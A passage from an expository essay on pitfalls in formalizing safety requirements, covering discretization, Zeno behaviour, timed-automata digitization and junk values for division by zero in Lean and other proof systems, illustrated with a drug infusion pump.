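The amount stops changing when kA = u, so it settles at u/k. It is convenient to measure the level as a fraction of that final amount, a = kA/u. Then a′ = k(1 − a), and if the patient starts with no drug, the solution is

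a(t) = 1 − e^(−kt)

Because e^(−kt) is always positive, the level never passes 1. If the final amount is within the clinicians' limit, the infusion is safe at every instant.

A translator who prefers fixed steps needs an update rule. The simplest is Euler's method, which takes the rate of change at the start of a step and applies it to the whole step. For a step of length h,

aₙ₊₁ = aₙ + hk(1 − aₙ)

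If hk = 1.5, the levels are 0, 1.5, 0.75, 1.125 and so on, so the claim that the level never passes 1 is false in this model. The body contains no drug at the start, so it clears none, and Euler's method keeps the clearance rate at zero until the step ends. The step lasts about 2.2 half-lives (a half-life is the time the body takes to clear half the drug).

Each Euler step multiplies the gap between the level and 1 by 1 − hk. If hk is at most 1, the level never passes 1. If hk is between 1 and 2, the level overshoots 1 and then settles, and if hk is exactly 2, it alternates between 0 and 2 forever. If hk is above 2, the level diverges. With hk = 2.5, for example, the first four levels are 0, 2.5, −1.25 and 4.375, and the third would mean a negative amount of drug in the patient.

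In the continuous model, the gap shrinks by a factor of e^(−hk) over the same interval. A fixed-step model can simply use that factor:

1 − aₙ₊₁ = e^(−hk) × (1 − aₙ)

After n steps the gap is e^(−nhk), exactly what the continuous solution gives at time nh. The two models therefore agree at every sample point, however long the steps are. Discrete time is not at fault here. The overshoot comes from Euler's rule, which replaces e^(−hk) with 1 − hk. The two factors are close when hk is small, but 1 − hk becomes negative once hk passes 1, and e^(−hk) never does. (A processor also rounds each step, but that error is negligible here.)

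Another common rule, backward Euler, uses the rate of change at the end of the step, which multiplies the gap by 1/(1 + hk). The table compares the three rules for hk = 1.5.

| Steps taken | Exact rule | Euler | Backward Euler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.777 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.950 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.989 | 1.125 | 0.936 |
| 4 | 0.998 | 0.938 | 0.974 |

The levels computed with backward Euler never exceed 1, whatever the step length, so the method gives the right answer about the upper limit even though the levels are wrong. It would give a wrong answer if the clinicians also required the level to reach 0.75 by the end of the first step.

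Even short steps can change whether a model meets a requirement. With hk = 0.1, ten Euler steps take the level to 0.651, when the true level is 0.632. This overestimate is safe when checking that the level stays below an upper limit. But if the drug must reach 0.64 by then to work, the Euler model meets the requirement even though the level in the patient is too low.

### Before or after the dose

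Now suppose the pump gives separate injections of size D, one half-life apart. Between injections, the body clears half of the drug in it. In the long run, the level is 2D just after each injection and falls to D just before the next. The clinicians have set a limit of 1.5D.

The translator decides to record one level per injection, which can be the level just before it or just after:

- Before: the next level is (level + D)/2. Starting from zero, the levels are 0, 0.5D, 0.75D, 0.875D and so on, always below D.
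- After: the next level is level/2 + D. The levels are D, 1.5D, 1.75D, 1.875D and so on, always below 2D.

Both rules are exact, so the discrepancy does not come from a numerical method. A translator who records the level before each injection can prove that the recorded level never exceeds 1.5D, while one who records it afterwards finds that it exceeds 1.5D at the third injection, as the patient's level does. The requirement doesn't specify when to record the level, and "the level at step n" accurately describes both lists.

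More frequent records remove the disagreement if the level stays above the limit for long enough. In the long run, the level is above 1.5D for about 0.415 of each interval. With two equally spaced records per interval, one of them just before the injection, the highest recorded level approaches 1.41D, so the false theorem still holds for the recorded levels. With three, it approaches 1.59D, and the theorem fails. If the limit is 1.9D, the level is above it for less time, and it takes 14 records per interval to detect this.

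Continuous time has no such gap, because the level stays above the limit for a while after the injection. The only problem, a minor one, is that the level has two values at the instant of the injection, and an ordinary function of time can have only one. Hybrid models often solve this with superdense time, which Manna and Pnueli introduced. It pairs each real-numbered time with a counter, so the level at hour 3 can be D at (3, 0) and 2D at (3, 1). As *Models of Time for a Computational World* explains, this allows a cause and its effect to be simultaneous and still have an order.

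### Infinitely many events in a finite time

Jumps bring their own danger, since infinitely many can occur in a finite time. The course notes *EE291E Hybrid Systems Lecture 1* describe a bouncing ball that loses a fixed proportion of its speed at every bounce. If it keeps half its speed each time, each flight between bounces lasts half as long as the one before. If the first flight takes one second, the later ones together take one more, so the ball bounces infinitely often within two seconds. This is called Zeno behaviour, after the Greek philosopher who divided a finite journey into infinitely many stages.

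A real ball does come to rest, so the model of it is only slightly idealized. In a controller, the same pattern can make a safety theorem worthless. Suppose the pump's controller predicts that the drug level will reach the limit in 60 minutes. To save its battery, it sleeps for half the remaining time, checks the level, and repeats. It will stop the infusion at the first check where the level has reached the limit. The checks come at 30, 45, 52.5, 56.25 minutes, and so on. The level is below the limit at every check, and no check takes place at or after 60 minutes.

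In many hybrid models, "always" means "in every state that the system can reach by finitely many flows and jumps". If each flow ends at the next check, the pump cannot reach minute 60 in finitely many flows, so the level is "always" below the limit in this sense. The proof is correct, but a real patient does reach minute 60, and the theorem does not cover what happens from then on.

Henzinger (1991), in *Temporal Specification and Verification of Real-Time Systems*, identifies Zeno behaviour as a pitfall of treating time like any other program variable, since real time increases without bound. The usual remedy is to require progress, meaning that the sequence must eventually reach any given time. Misra (2018), in *A Note on Digitization of Real-Time Models and Logics*, includes this requirement in the definition of a timed sequence.

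This requirement does not fix the pump proof. Under Misra's definition, a system satisfies a specification if the specification allows all the system's sequences. The sleepy controller produces only Zeno sequences, so discarding them leaves none. An empty collection satisfies every specification, including "the level is always zero". The translator therefore also has to prove that time can continue from every state the system can reach. A minimum sleep of one second would ensure this. The safety proof would then fail, correctly, because the pump can run for up to a second after the level reaches the limit.

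### Event-triggered and time-triggered controllers

That last second raises the question of when a controller can act. An event-triggered controller acts whenever a certain condition arises, such as the drug level reaching the limit. A time-triggered controller acts at intervals of at most a given length and does not detect what happens in between. Platzer (2013), in *Lecture Notes on Events & Delays*, works through both for a ping-pong ball that must stay between heights 0 and 5, with a paddle that can knock it down when it is between 4 and 5.

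In Platzer's hybrid programs, a controller's actions alternate with flows that follow a differential equation. A flow can last any length of time but must stay within a stated domain. In his model of a ball and a paddle, if the domain only requires the ball to be above the ground, a single flow can carry it past the paddle before the controller has a turn. Adding "height at most 5" to the domain forces the flow to stop in time and makes the safety theorem provable, but for a bad reason. Platzer comments that "physics is unpleasantly non-negotiable", yet the model now rules out a ball above 5 whatever the paddle does.

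His repair adds a separate flow for heights of 5 and above. The flow for lower heights must stop at 5 so that the controller can act, but the ball can then continue upward if the controller does nothing. The new model exposed a real fault in the controller, which could hit the ball twice at the same height and send it up again with the second hit. With the rule that the paddle hits only a rising ball, the theorem is true and not vacuous.

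The proof still assumes that the controller acts at the instant the ball reaches 5, which would require continuous sensing. Platzer calls such control "hard or impossible to implement" because real controllers run only every so often.

The time-triggered version adds a clock and requires the controller to run at least once per unit of time. Gravity is set to 1 for simplicity. A controller that acts only when it detects the ball between heights 4 and 5 now fails, because a ball at height 3 with an upward speed of 3.5 reaches height 6 one unit later, passing the paddle between checks. The controller must therefore predict where the ball will be. After one unit, a ball at height h with speed v will be at h + v − ½, and the controller can hit it now if that is above 5.

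Even this controller can let the ball pass 5 between checks. A ball at height 4.9 with speed 0.5 will be back at 4.9 after one time unit, so the controller does not act, but the ball peaks at 5.025 halfway through. Platzer adds a test of whether the ball has enough energy to rise above 5. That version is safe but nearly useless, because a ball with that much energy has it from the beginning, so the paddle strikes while the ball is still near the ground. His final controller applies the energy test only when the ball is slow enough that it might peak between checks, and he reports that this version is provable.

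He asks students why the theorem is not false, since a very fast ball just above the ground could bounce and pass 5 in less than one unit of time. The domain forces the flow to stop at the ground, so the controller also runs at every bounce, and the time-triggered model still has an event trigger. If the ball lands at speed 10, the bounce sends it up at 10, the prediction test triggers the paddle, and the paddle sends it down at 10 again. The ball is already on the ground and cannot fall, so the model repeats the bounce and the hit forever without any time passing. The verified theorem holds for such balls because of this Zeno behaviour.

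The time-triggered controller is the one engineers can build, because its proof needs only a maximum reaction time, which they can check a processor against. Platzer suggests first verifying an event-triggered design, which is simpler, and then refining it into a time-triggered one. If the proof of the refined design fails, the original design probably depended on reactions that were too fast.

The refinement is short for the pump's steady infusion. An event-triggered controller stops the infusion when A reaches the limit. If the controller takes a reading every h minutes, the amount can grow by at most uh between readings, so the controller must stop the infusion as soon as A + uh exceeds the limit. At 0.2 mg a minute with a limit of 10 mg, it must stop above 9.8 mg if it takes readings every minute, and above 8 mg if it takes them every ten minutes. The amount has no hidden peak like the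 ball's, because at a constant infusion rate it moves steadily towards u/k.

A more general bound is available when the controller responds smoothly to the state. Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019), in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, compare a controller that adjusts its action continuously with one that holds each action for a time δt. They prove that the two systems' states at time t differ by at most

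δt × (C/K) × e^(Kt)

where C is a constant and K limits how strongly the rate of change depends on the state. This is a transfer result. If the continuous system keeps a margin wider than the bound, the stepped system is safe at its sample points. Halving the step halves the bound, but the bound grows exponentially with the length of the treatment. If K equals the pump's k, the last factor is 1,024 after ten half-lives. The lemma therefore suits a treatment with a fixed end better than a "never" with no end, and it does not apply to a paddle or a valve that switches abruptly at a threshold.

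### When whole-number time is enough

Some requirements on the timing of events need no margin. In *What good are digital clocks?*, Henzinger, Manna and Pnueli (1992) showed that, for a large class of systems and properties, a proof of correctness that considers only observations at whole-number times carries over completely to continuous time.

Engineers often model real-time systems as timed automata, which are state machines with clocks. For example, a transition may require a clock's value to be at most 5 and may reset it to zero. One practical reason to use whole-number times is that an algorithm can then decide, for any two timed automata, whether all the behaviours of one are also behaviours of the other. No algorithm can do this in every case when times are real numbers.

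The method is called digitization, and Ouaknine and Worrell, in *Revisiting Digitization, Robustness, and Decidability for Timed Automata*, give exact definitions. Choose a number ε between 0 and 1. Round each event's time down if its fractional part is less than ε, and up otherwise, using the same ε for the whole sequence. Different values of ε correspond to digital clocks that tick at different moments. The result needs two conditions:

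- The system is closed under digitization: if a sequence is possible, so are all its rounded versions.
- The specification is closed under inverse digitization: if all the rounded versions of a sequence are acceptable, so is the sequence itself.

If both conditions hold, it is enough to check the sequences with whole-number times. By the condition on the system, the rounded versions of any possible sequence are also possible. Their times are whole numbers, so the check covers them. If they are all acceptable, then by the condition on the specification the original sequence is acceptable too.

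Suppose a nurse must respond to an alarm within 5 minutes. The alarm sounds at 0.4 minutes and the nurse responds at 5.7, 0.3 minutes late. With ε = 0.3 the times round to 1 and 6, and with ε = 0.8 they round to 0 and 5, so the response looks punctual in both cases. With ε = 0.5 they round to 0 and 6, and the response looks late. Every late response looks late for some ε, and a punctual one never does, because rounding with a fixed ε preserves the order of events and shifts of whole minutes.

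This requirement is a time-bounded response property, one of the classes that Henzinger and colleagues name. Another is time-bounded invariance, such as a ban on further doses for 10 minutes after each dose. Misra adds qualitative properties, which depend only on the order of states and not on their times. The bounds must be whole numbers, but engineers can change the unit. For example, a bound of half an hour becomes 1 if they measure time in half-hours.

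A requirement for an exact time falls outside the class. Suppose a blood test is valid only if a reading falls exactly one hour after the dose. The pump takes one reading during the first hour and another during the second, no more than an hour apart. With whole-number times, the readings can only be at 0 and 1, at 1 and 1, or at 1 and 2. Each case includes a reading at exactly one hour, so the requirement passes. In continuous time, the pump can take its readings at 0.9 and 1.1 hours, and the requirement fails. The pump meets the condition on systems, but the requirement does not meet the condition on specifications, because every rounded version of 0.9 and 1.1 contains a 1 and the original does not.

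Systems can fail their condition too. Henzinger's example is a system whose only behaviour is to change state at time 0.5. If a translator keeps only the behaviours with whole-number times, none remain, and the empty model satisfies every specification, as happened with the sleepy pump.

Digitization differs from taking a reading at every whole hour because it keeps every event, moving each to a whole-number time and allowing several to share one. In the example of repeated doses, the levels before and after an injection would both remain in the sequence, while fixed-step sampling would drop one of them. Whether events may share a time is itself an encoding choice, and Ouaknine and Worrell note that digitization makes little sense if they may not.

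Ouaknine and Worrell prove that an algorithm can decide whether a timed automaton is closed under digitization, but that no algorithm can decide in general whether it is closed under inverse digitization. In practice, people rely on classes of specification already proved to be closed under inverse digitization. On the system side, a model in which every clock condition uses "at most" or "at least" is always closed under digitization. Replacing "less than" with "at most" and "greater than" with "at least" puts a model in this form, but it can add behaviour. For example, if clocks x and y start together, "x less than 1 and y greater than 1" is impossible, while "x at most 1 and y at least 1" is true when both clocks read exactly 1. The enlarged model is still safe to verify because it includes everything the original can do, but it may raise false alarms. Ouaknine and Worrell found that an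 earlier paper had wrongly treated this substitution as exact, and they gave a more careful construction.

Digitization concerns the times at which a system changes state, so it justifies using discrete time for the nurse's response but not for the drug level, which changes continuously between events. The translator still needs an exact step formula or an error bound for the drug level.

### Action values in continuous time

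Some concepts make sense in discrete time but become trivial in continuous time. Tallec and colleagues documented an example in reinforcement learning, where a program learns to act by trial and reward. Many such programs learn an action value, Q(s, a), which is the total future reward to expect from taking action a in state s for one step and following the usual policy afterwards. The program then picks the action with the highest value. The state value, V(s), is the total future reward to expect from following the usual policy from state s onward.

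If a step lasts δt, the chosen action affects the reward and the next state only in proportion to δt. After that, the policy is the same whatever the action was. Under suitable smoothness assumptions, Tallec and colleagues prove that

Q(s, a) = V(s) + O(δt)

where O(δt) stands for a term that shrinks at least in proportion to δt. Suppose the pump's controller can infuse 1 or 2 mg per minute. Over a ten-minute step, the choice makes a difference of 10 mg. Over a tenth of a second, it makes a difference of less than 0.002 mg, and the errors in a learned estimate of Q can easily hide the effect. In the limit the action makes no difference to Q at all.

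In discrete time, the specification "The controller always picks an action with the highest action value" constrains the controller for any positive step length. In continuous time, all the actions have the same value, so every controller satisfies the specification.

In 2019, Tallec and colleagues measured how step length affects learning by training a standard method, DDPG, and their own method on five simulated control tasks. As the steps became shorter, DDPG's performance fell on two tasks (a four-legged walker and a running "half-cheetah") and became more erratic on a third, a pendulum. Their own method was fairly stable on three of the five. On the half-cheetah it was not clearly independent of the step length, and on balancing a pole on a cart, the results were too noisy to interpret. The experiments did not include methods that learn a policy directly from its own recent behaviour.

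Their method learns a rescaled quantity, the advantage of an action per unit of time:

(Q(s, a) − V(s)) / δt

As δt shrinks, the numerator and the denominator both approach zero, but their quotient has a limit that still distinguishes better actions from worse ones. To state this in continuous time, a translator has to write the limit, because setting δt to zero in the formula gives zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

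## Division by zero and other undefined expressions

In Mathlib, zero divided by zero is zero. A translator who set δt to zero in the advantage formula would therefore see no error, and every action would have an advantage of zero.

Division is a partial function, meaning it has no value for some inputs. The square root and the derivative are also partial, since negative numbers have no real square root and a function has no derivative where it jumps. The pump's requirement includes the dose per kilogram, D/w, where D is the dose and w is the recorded weight, which may be 0. A textbook can leave D/0 undefined, but a formal language needs a rule for it, and that rule affects what a theorem about D/w means.

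### Why a logic needs a rule for 1/0

Brown (2024), in *Semantics of Division for Polynomial Solvers*, shows that ordinary logic conflicts with the natural rule that an equation or inequality is never true if it involves dividing by zero. Under this rule, the claim that 1/x² < 0 for some x is false, because 1/x² is positive for every x except 0, and at 0 the rule makes the inequality untrue. The opposite claim, that 1/x² ≥ 0 for every x, should therefore be true, but it is also false because the rule makes that inequality untrue at 0 as well. The rule also makes 1/0 = 1/0 false, although everything should equal itself.

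Lean and many other proof assistants avoid undefined expressions by making every function total, so that it has a value for every input of the right type. Lean's division takes two real numbers and returns a real number, so 1/0 has type ℝ and its value must be some real number. The designers of a formal system can fix that number, leave it unspecified, forbid the expression, or adopt a different logic. The designers of floating point, who were building an arithmetic rather than a logic, added infinity to the numbers.

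### What 1/0 means in different systems

A junk value is an arbitrary but fixed value that a library gives to an operation where ordinary mathematics leaves it undefined. For division, the usual junk value is 0. Mathlib and Isabelle/HOL use it, and so do Mizar and HOL Light, according to *Adventures in Formalization 4* (Mulligan, 2015). Rocq's integers use it too. When Tiwari asked in *Division and Mod by 0* why Rocq's library contains a lemma that a/0 = 0, another user explained that Rocq cannot express a partially defined function. The library's operation is an "extended division", which agrees with ordinary division wherever that is defined.

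Two laws that Brown mentions, (xy)⁻¹ = x⁻¹y⁻¹ and (x⁻¹)⁻¹ = x, force 0⁻¹ to be 0. Let c be 0⁻¹. Because 0 × 0 = 0, the law for products gives c = c × c, so c is 0 or 1. If c were 1, inverting 0 twice would give 1, but the law for double inverses requires 0, so c is 0.

SMT solvers leave the value of x/0 open. These programs search for values that make a formula true, or show that none exist, and engineers use them widely to verify software. Their common input language, SMT-LIB, allows x/0 to be any real number, which can differ for each x. Microsoft's *Arithmetic*, part of the guide to the solver Z3, therefore calls division "under-specified". A solver can neither prove nor refute 1/0 = 0. As Brown points out, 3/x² + 2 = 0 has a solution under these rules, because x can be 0 and 3/0 can be −2.

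Leaving the value open also has a theoretical drawback. Tarski proved that an algorithm can decide any statement about polynomials over the real numbers. Jovanović (2026), in *Nonlinear Arithmetic with SMTLIB Division is Undecidable*, shows that this no longer holds once formulas can contain x/0 with an open value. A formula can require x/0 to be 0 whenever 0 ≤ x < 1, and (x + 1)/0 to equal x/0 + 1 for every x. The only function that meets both conditions is the one that rounds x down to a whole number. The equation x/0 = x then means that x is a whole number, so the solver would have to decide questions about equations in whole numbers, which no algorithm can do in general. Most standard test problems avoid this problem because they divide only by constants, but D/w divides by a variable.

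For machine integers, the same standard fixes the result, in a passage quoted in *div by 0*. Dividing an unsigned integer by zero gives a number whose binary digits are all 1, so in 8 bits, 50/0 is 255. The standard's designers chose a fixed value because it makes solvers simpler to build, and they acknowledge that not all users prefer it.

In Agda, division takes an extra argument, a proof that the divisor is not zero. Agda searches for this proof automatically, and the user must supply it only if the search fails, as Mulligan explains. Nobody can prove that 0 is not 0, so nobody can write 1/0. In PVS, the divisor must belong to a type of nonzero real numbers. According to *Undefined values, or what do we get when we divide by zero?* (Paulson, 2021), PVS generates conditions to prove from everything the user writes, including the statements of theorems, so anyone who writes D/w must show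 that w ≠ 0.

Lean once required such proofs too, as *A Formalization of the Generalized Quantum Stein's Lemma in Lean* (2025) reports, but they made substitution awkward. Suppose D/w contains a proof that w is not zero, and a user who knows that w = v wants to replace w with v. The replacement leaves a proof about w inside an expression about v, and Lean rejects the result.

IMPS, a proof assistant from the 1990s, uses a free logic, in which a formula can state that an expression is defined. Users can write 1/0, but it has no value, and any equation that contains it is false, including 1/0 = 1/0. As a result, "not less than" no longer means "at least", because "less than" and "at least" are both false for an undefined expression. Paulson notes that free logics have not caught on, perhaps because users have to deal with definedness all the time, though it is seldom a problem in practice.

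In floating point, 1/0 is infinity and 0/0 is NaN ("not a number"). Programming languages don't always return these values. In *No more ZeroDivisionError*, a discussion among Python users, one user shows that plain Python stops with an error on both divisions, while the numerical library NumPy returns infinity or NaN with a warning.

| System | Can a user write 1/0? | Is 1/0 = 0 provable? | What does x/x = 1 need? |
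|---|---|---|---|
| Lean with Mathlib | Yes | Yes | x ≠ 0 |
| Isabelle/HOL | Yes | Yes | x ≠ 0 |
| Rocq, integers | Yes | Yes | x ≠ 0 |
| SMT-LIB reals (Z3 and others) | Yes | No, and neither is 1/0 ≠ 0 | x ≠ 0 |
| SMT-LIB machine integers | Yes | No, the result is the largest unsigned number | x ≠ 0 |
| Agda | No | Nobody can state it | A proof of x ≠ 0 before anyone can write x/x |
| PVS | Only with an unprovable condition, 0 ≠ 0 | No | A proof of x ≠ 0 to make x/x legal |
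| IMPS | Yes | No, it is false | x ≠ 0 |
| Floating point | Yes | No, the result is infinity | x nonzero and finite |

Libraries for the same proof assistant can treat division by zero differently, so naming the assistant does not always identify the rule. In 2015, Mulligan found that the standard real numbers in Rocq (then called Coq) made 1/0 an unknown but defined number, while another Rocq library required a proof that the divisor was nonzero. Carneiro (2015), in *Adventures in Formalization 4*, added that in Metamath, which is based on set theory, 1/0 evaluates to the empty set.

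### The pump with a missing weight

Suppose the clinicians' limit L is 0.1 mg per kilogram, so a 70 kg patient may receive up to 7 mg. The nurse has not entered the weight, the software has recorded it as 0, and the controller proposes a dose of 50 mg.

Suppose a rule limits a drug's dose per kilogram with "D/w ≤ L", where the dose D is 50, the weight w is 0 and the limit L is 0.1. In Mathlib, 50/0 is 0, so the rule is satisfied. A translator might instead multiply both sides by w and write "D ≤ L·w", which is false because 50 is greater than 0. In floating point, 50/0 is infinity, which exceeds the limit, so a program that checks the dose per kilogram before each infusion would block the infusion.

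A controller that gives 50 mg to every patient without a recorded weight can therefore satisfy a theorem that D/w never exceeds L, and Lean's kernel will accept the proof. The clinicians would see no problem either, because they learned at school that D/w ≤ L and D ≤ Lw are interchangeable. In Lean they are interchangeable only when w is positive, and the theorem that converts one into the other requires this.

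In this case the real-number model is wrong and the floating-point program is safe, but that depends on the program's arithmetic. A controller written in Lean with natural numbers would reproduce the fault when it ran, because Lean's natural-number division returns 0 when the divisor is 0. The Lean reference manual gives 5 / 0 = 0 as an example. In *1/0 = 0*, Wayne defends this convention for theorem provers but would prefer that a program raise an error.

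Infinity is not always the safer value. Suppose the clinicians also set a minimum effective dose M of 0.05 mg per kilogram. If the weight is missing, any positive dose meets this minimum in the floating-point program, but no dose does in Mathlib. The table shows both requirements for a dose of 50 mg and a weight of 0.

| Encoding | Value of D/w | D/w ≤ L | D/w ≥ M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathlib | 0 | True | False |
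| Floating point | Infinity | False | True |
| SMT-LIB reals | Open | Not settled | Not settled |
| IMPS | None | False | False |
| Agda, PVS | Not allowed without a proof of w ≠ 0 | – | – |

With an SMT solver, the effect of division by zero depends on the query. To verify the controller, engineers use the solver to look for a case in which D/w exceeds L. The solver can set w = 0 and 50/0 = 1,000, which exposes the missing weight. To find a suitable dose, they look for values that satisfy D/w ≤ L. The solver can then set w = 0 and 50/0 = 0.05, and report that 50 mg is suitable.

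The usual remedy is to add a condition on the weight, called a guard, but a translator can add it in two ways:

- If w > 0, then D/w ≤ L.
- w > 0 and D/w ≤ L.

When the weight is missing, the condition fails, so the "if" version requires nothing and is true, while the "and" version is false. For doses, weights and limits that are never negative, the "if" version is logically equivalent to the unguarded Mathlib statement. The only benefit of adding the condition is to show readers that the theorem does not cover patients without a recorded weight.

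Even when software adds guards automatically, the result can depend on how the translator words the requirement. Brown describes how two computer algebra systems, Mathematica and Maple, attach "the divisor is not zero, and" to each comparison that contains a division. At w = 0, the guarded version of "D/w ≤ L" is false, but the guarded version of "it is not the case that D/w > L" is true because the guard ends up inside the "not". Brown also gives an example in which adding guards before a routine rewriting step gives the opposite answer from adding them after it.

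If the pump's software does not start until the weight is positive, every system in the table gives the same value for D/w, apart from rounding, and the rearranged inequality is equivalent to the original. Once the engineers have proved that the software behaves this way, the translator can use any of the encodings. Without that proof, only the division-free version, D ≤ L·w, gives a sensible answer, because it allows no drug until somebody has recorded a weight.

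### Subtracting natural numbers

Suppose the pump gives whole milligrams, so the translator uses natural numbers, and the experts define the patient's remaining allowance:

allowance left = limit − given

In Lean, subtracting one natural number from another always gives a natural number, and the result is 0 when the difference would be negative. Lean's *Natural numbers* calls this truncated subtraction and includes a theorem that 5 − 10 = 0. If a model uses this subtraction to calculate how much more of a drug a pump may give, a patient who has had 13 mg against a limit of 10 mg has a remaining allowance of 0, the same as a patient who has had exactly 10 mg.

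A translator can prove that the allowance left is never negative without knowing anything about the pump, and the theorem holds even for a pump that never stops. An alarm programmed to sound when the allowance falls below zero would never sound. Some familiar algebra also fails. Because 10 − 13 is 0, (10 − 13) + 13 is 13, and the law that would give 10 holds only if the pump has given no more than the limit.

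With integers, the allowance would be −3 and the theorem would correctly fail. The translator could also avoid subtraction by writing "given ≤ limit".

Truncation can also be what the experts want. If the controller's next dose must not exceed the remaining allowance, truncated subtraction correctly limits that dose to 0. Integer subtraction would limit it to −3 mg, which the translator would need another rule to interpret. Voss (2023), in *Opaque junk values for partial functions*, proposed hiding the junk values in Lean so that nobody could use them to prove equations such as 1 − 2 = 3 − 6. Other users replied that the fixed value makes useful theorems possible, and by the end of the discussion Voss agreed that 1 − 2 = 0 is probably the best practical choice.

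Lean also has a partial subtraction, which returns "no value" when the result would be negative, but *Some Junk Theorems in Lean* uses it to prove that 2 − 3 is infinite. The proof works because Mathlib builds the extended natural numbers, which include infinity, from the same "a number or no value" type and uses "no value" to represent infinity.

### Square roots, logarithms and derivatives

In Mathlib, the square root of a negative number and the logarithm of 0 are both 0, but the logarithm of −2 is log 2, or about 0.693. Joseph Myers, who took part in the discussion with Voss, pointed out that several real functions return the real part of the corresponding complex function when the input is outside their usual domain. The square root of −1 is i, whose real part is 0, and the complex logarithm of −2 has real part log 2.

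*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026), a study of defects in collections of Lean problems, lists such hazards but wrongly gives 0 as the logarithm of every negative number and as the arcsine of every number outside the range from −1 to 1. Myers is right in both cases. For example, Mathlib's arcsine of 2 is π/2. If specialists can get these values wrong in a list of warnings, a clinician auditing a formal model is unlikely to know them.

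The values matter if the pump estimates how fast the patient clears the drug. With two readings A₁ and A₂, taken a time t apart with no drug given in between, the clearance rate is

k = log(A₁/A₂) / t

Suppose the first reading is 10 mg and the second should be 5, but a faulty sensor returns −5. Mathlib's logarithm ignores the sign, so the formula still gives the correct rate, log 2 divided by t. If the sensor returns 0 instead, Mathlib evaluates 10/0 as 0 and then log 0 as 0. The estimated clearance rate is then zero, although a reading of 0, taken literally, would mean that the body had cleared all the drug.

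Derivatives also have a junk value. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025), which describes an AI system for proving theorems in Lean, reproduces a list of Mathlib's conventions, including the rule that the derivative is 0 wherever a function has none. In the earlier example of a pump that gives separate injections, the drug level falls between injections, so its derivative is negative. At each injection the level jumps, so it has no derivative and Mathlib returns 0. The theorem "the rate of change of the drug level is never positive" is therefore true, even though the level jumps upward at every injection.

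This theorem can't be used in Lean to deduce that the level never rises, because the rule for that deduction requires the level to have a derivative. A translator can avoid the misleading theorem by replacing the derivative function with Mathlib's HasDerivAt relation, which states that a function has a particular derivative at a particular point. If the function has no derivative there, the relation is false for every number. The statement "At every instant the level has a derivative that is at most 0" is then false, as it should be.

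A requirement about the peak drug level can go wrong in the same way. The natural formal version of a peak is the supremum, the smallest number that no level exceeds. In *hyperreal.lean in math lib* (Stanescu, 2020), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard explains that the supremum of an unbounded set of real numbers is 0 in Mathlib. Under Euler's method with hk = 2.5, the levels swing more and more widely and have no upper bound, so their peak in Mathlib is 0, and the model that behaves worst meets the requirement that the peak must not exceed 1.

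### The case for junk values

People who build proof libraries know about these effects and have good reasons for accepting them. Paulson, who created Isabelle, points out that many laws of division need no conditions if x/0 is 0. One is (a/b)(c/d) = (ac)/(bd), and another is

(a + b)/c = a/c + b/c

With c = 0, both sides are 0. If the junk value were 37, as Buzzard says he once proposed, the left side would be 37 and the right side 74. Without a junk value, users would have to prove that c is not zero every time they used the law. *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) describes the result as a cascade of trivial theorems that somebody has to prove again for every division.

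Jireh Loreaux, who defended the convention in a December 2025 discussion, suggested trying to write 1/((2/3) + (4/5)) with a version of division that requires nonzero divisors. A user must prove that 3 and 5 are nonzero, and then that 2/3 + 4/5 is nonzero, before Lean accepts the expression. Loreaux posted helper code that handles the numerals, but the user must still supply a proof for the outer denominator. In a long pharmacological formula, these proofs would outnumber the parts of the formula that matter.

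The convention also doesn't make false theorems provable. A familiar trick "proves" that 1 = 0 by dividing by zero. In Lean, multiplying both sides of 1/0 = 0 by 0 gives (1/0) × 0 = 0. Replacing the left side with 1 would take the law (a/b) × b = a, which in Lean requires b ≠ 0. Wayne traces the usual counterarguments to an assumption that the convention gives 0 a multiplicative inverse. It doesn't, because 0 × (1/0) is 0, and a number times its inverse must be 1.

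Buzzard told Stanescu that users have to be careful in the statements of theorems but not in the proofs. A proof that uses Lean's division could begin by defining a new operation that equals a/b when b is not zero and 0 otherwise. Nobody would object to such a definition in a paper, and results proved with it about other matters would still be true. Paulson concludes by the same reasoning that a theorem is safe if its statement does not involve division. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, mentions only whole numbers, addition and powers, so junk values in its proof could not change its meaning.

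This defence settles the question of soundness. But the pump's requirement is a statement, and it does contain a division.

### Theorems that readers misunderstand

The discussion that Loreaux joined began with an objection from Boldt (2025), in *Division by zero; integrating non-integrable functions*. Boldt had just finished a Lean textbook and accepted that the convention might not lead to wrong proofs, but he worried that people would misinterpret Lean's theorems or formalize known mathematics incorrectly. When he reads a/b = 0, he concludes that a is 0, and it does not occur to him that b might be. He had the same worry about integrals, for which Mathlib also uses 0 as a junk value.

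Loreaux answered that the benefits are worth the risk of misinterpretation. Bhavik Mehta conceded that the convention can lead to "reasonable looking statements not meaning what they should mean", but insisted that Lean would never accept an incorrect proof. The two sides agree on the facts but differ on how much the misreadings matter. A mathematician who uses a library theorem in a further proof usually discovers a misreading when the next step fails. A safety requirement is often the last statement to be proved, so there is no later proof to expose the mistake.

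*Formalizing inverse problems in the age of AI* (Clason, Helin and colleagues, 2026) describes a Lean library that AI agents wrote from the researchers' informal text. One lemma was that if a space U has finite dimension and a space V has a larger dimension, then V contains a nonzero vector at right angles to everything in U. The agents used a Mathlib function that returns dimension as a natural number, and returns 0 for infinite-dimensional spaces. The condition "the dimension of U is less than the dimension of V" therefore fails for every infinite-dimensional V, so the formal lemma, unlike the informal one, did not cover those spaces.

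The mistake was hard to find because the formal lemma was true and useful for finite-dimensional spaces. A test for conditions that nothing can satisfy would not have detected the mistake. Clason and colleagues replaced the function with one that measures dimension as a cardinal number, which can be infinite. They conclude that a reviewer must know the junk value of every function in a statement to read it correctly.

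Even that knowledge can go out of date. Buzzard (2024), in *guaranteed junk value*, recalled that Mathlib's value for the square root of −1 had probably changed at least once, and asked whether it might switch again between 0 and 1. Mario Carneiro replied that anyone who made such a change would see its effects throughout Mathlib. That protects theorems inside the library, but not a pump manufacturer whose requirement mentions a square root and who installs the new version a year later.

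### The zeta function at 1

The Riemann zeta function shows that a junk value can affect a statement with no visible division. For complex numbers s with real part above 1, ζ(s) is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, and mathematicians extend it to every complex number except 1. The extended function is zero at the negative even integers. The Riemann hypothesis is the conjecture that all its other zeros have real part ½.

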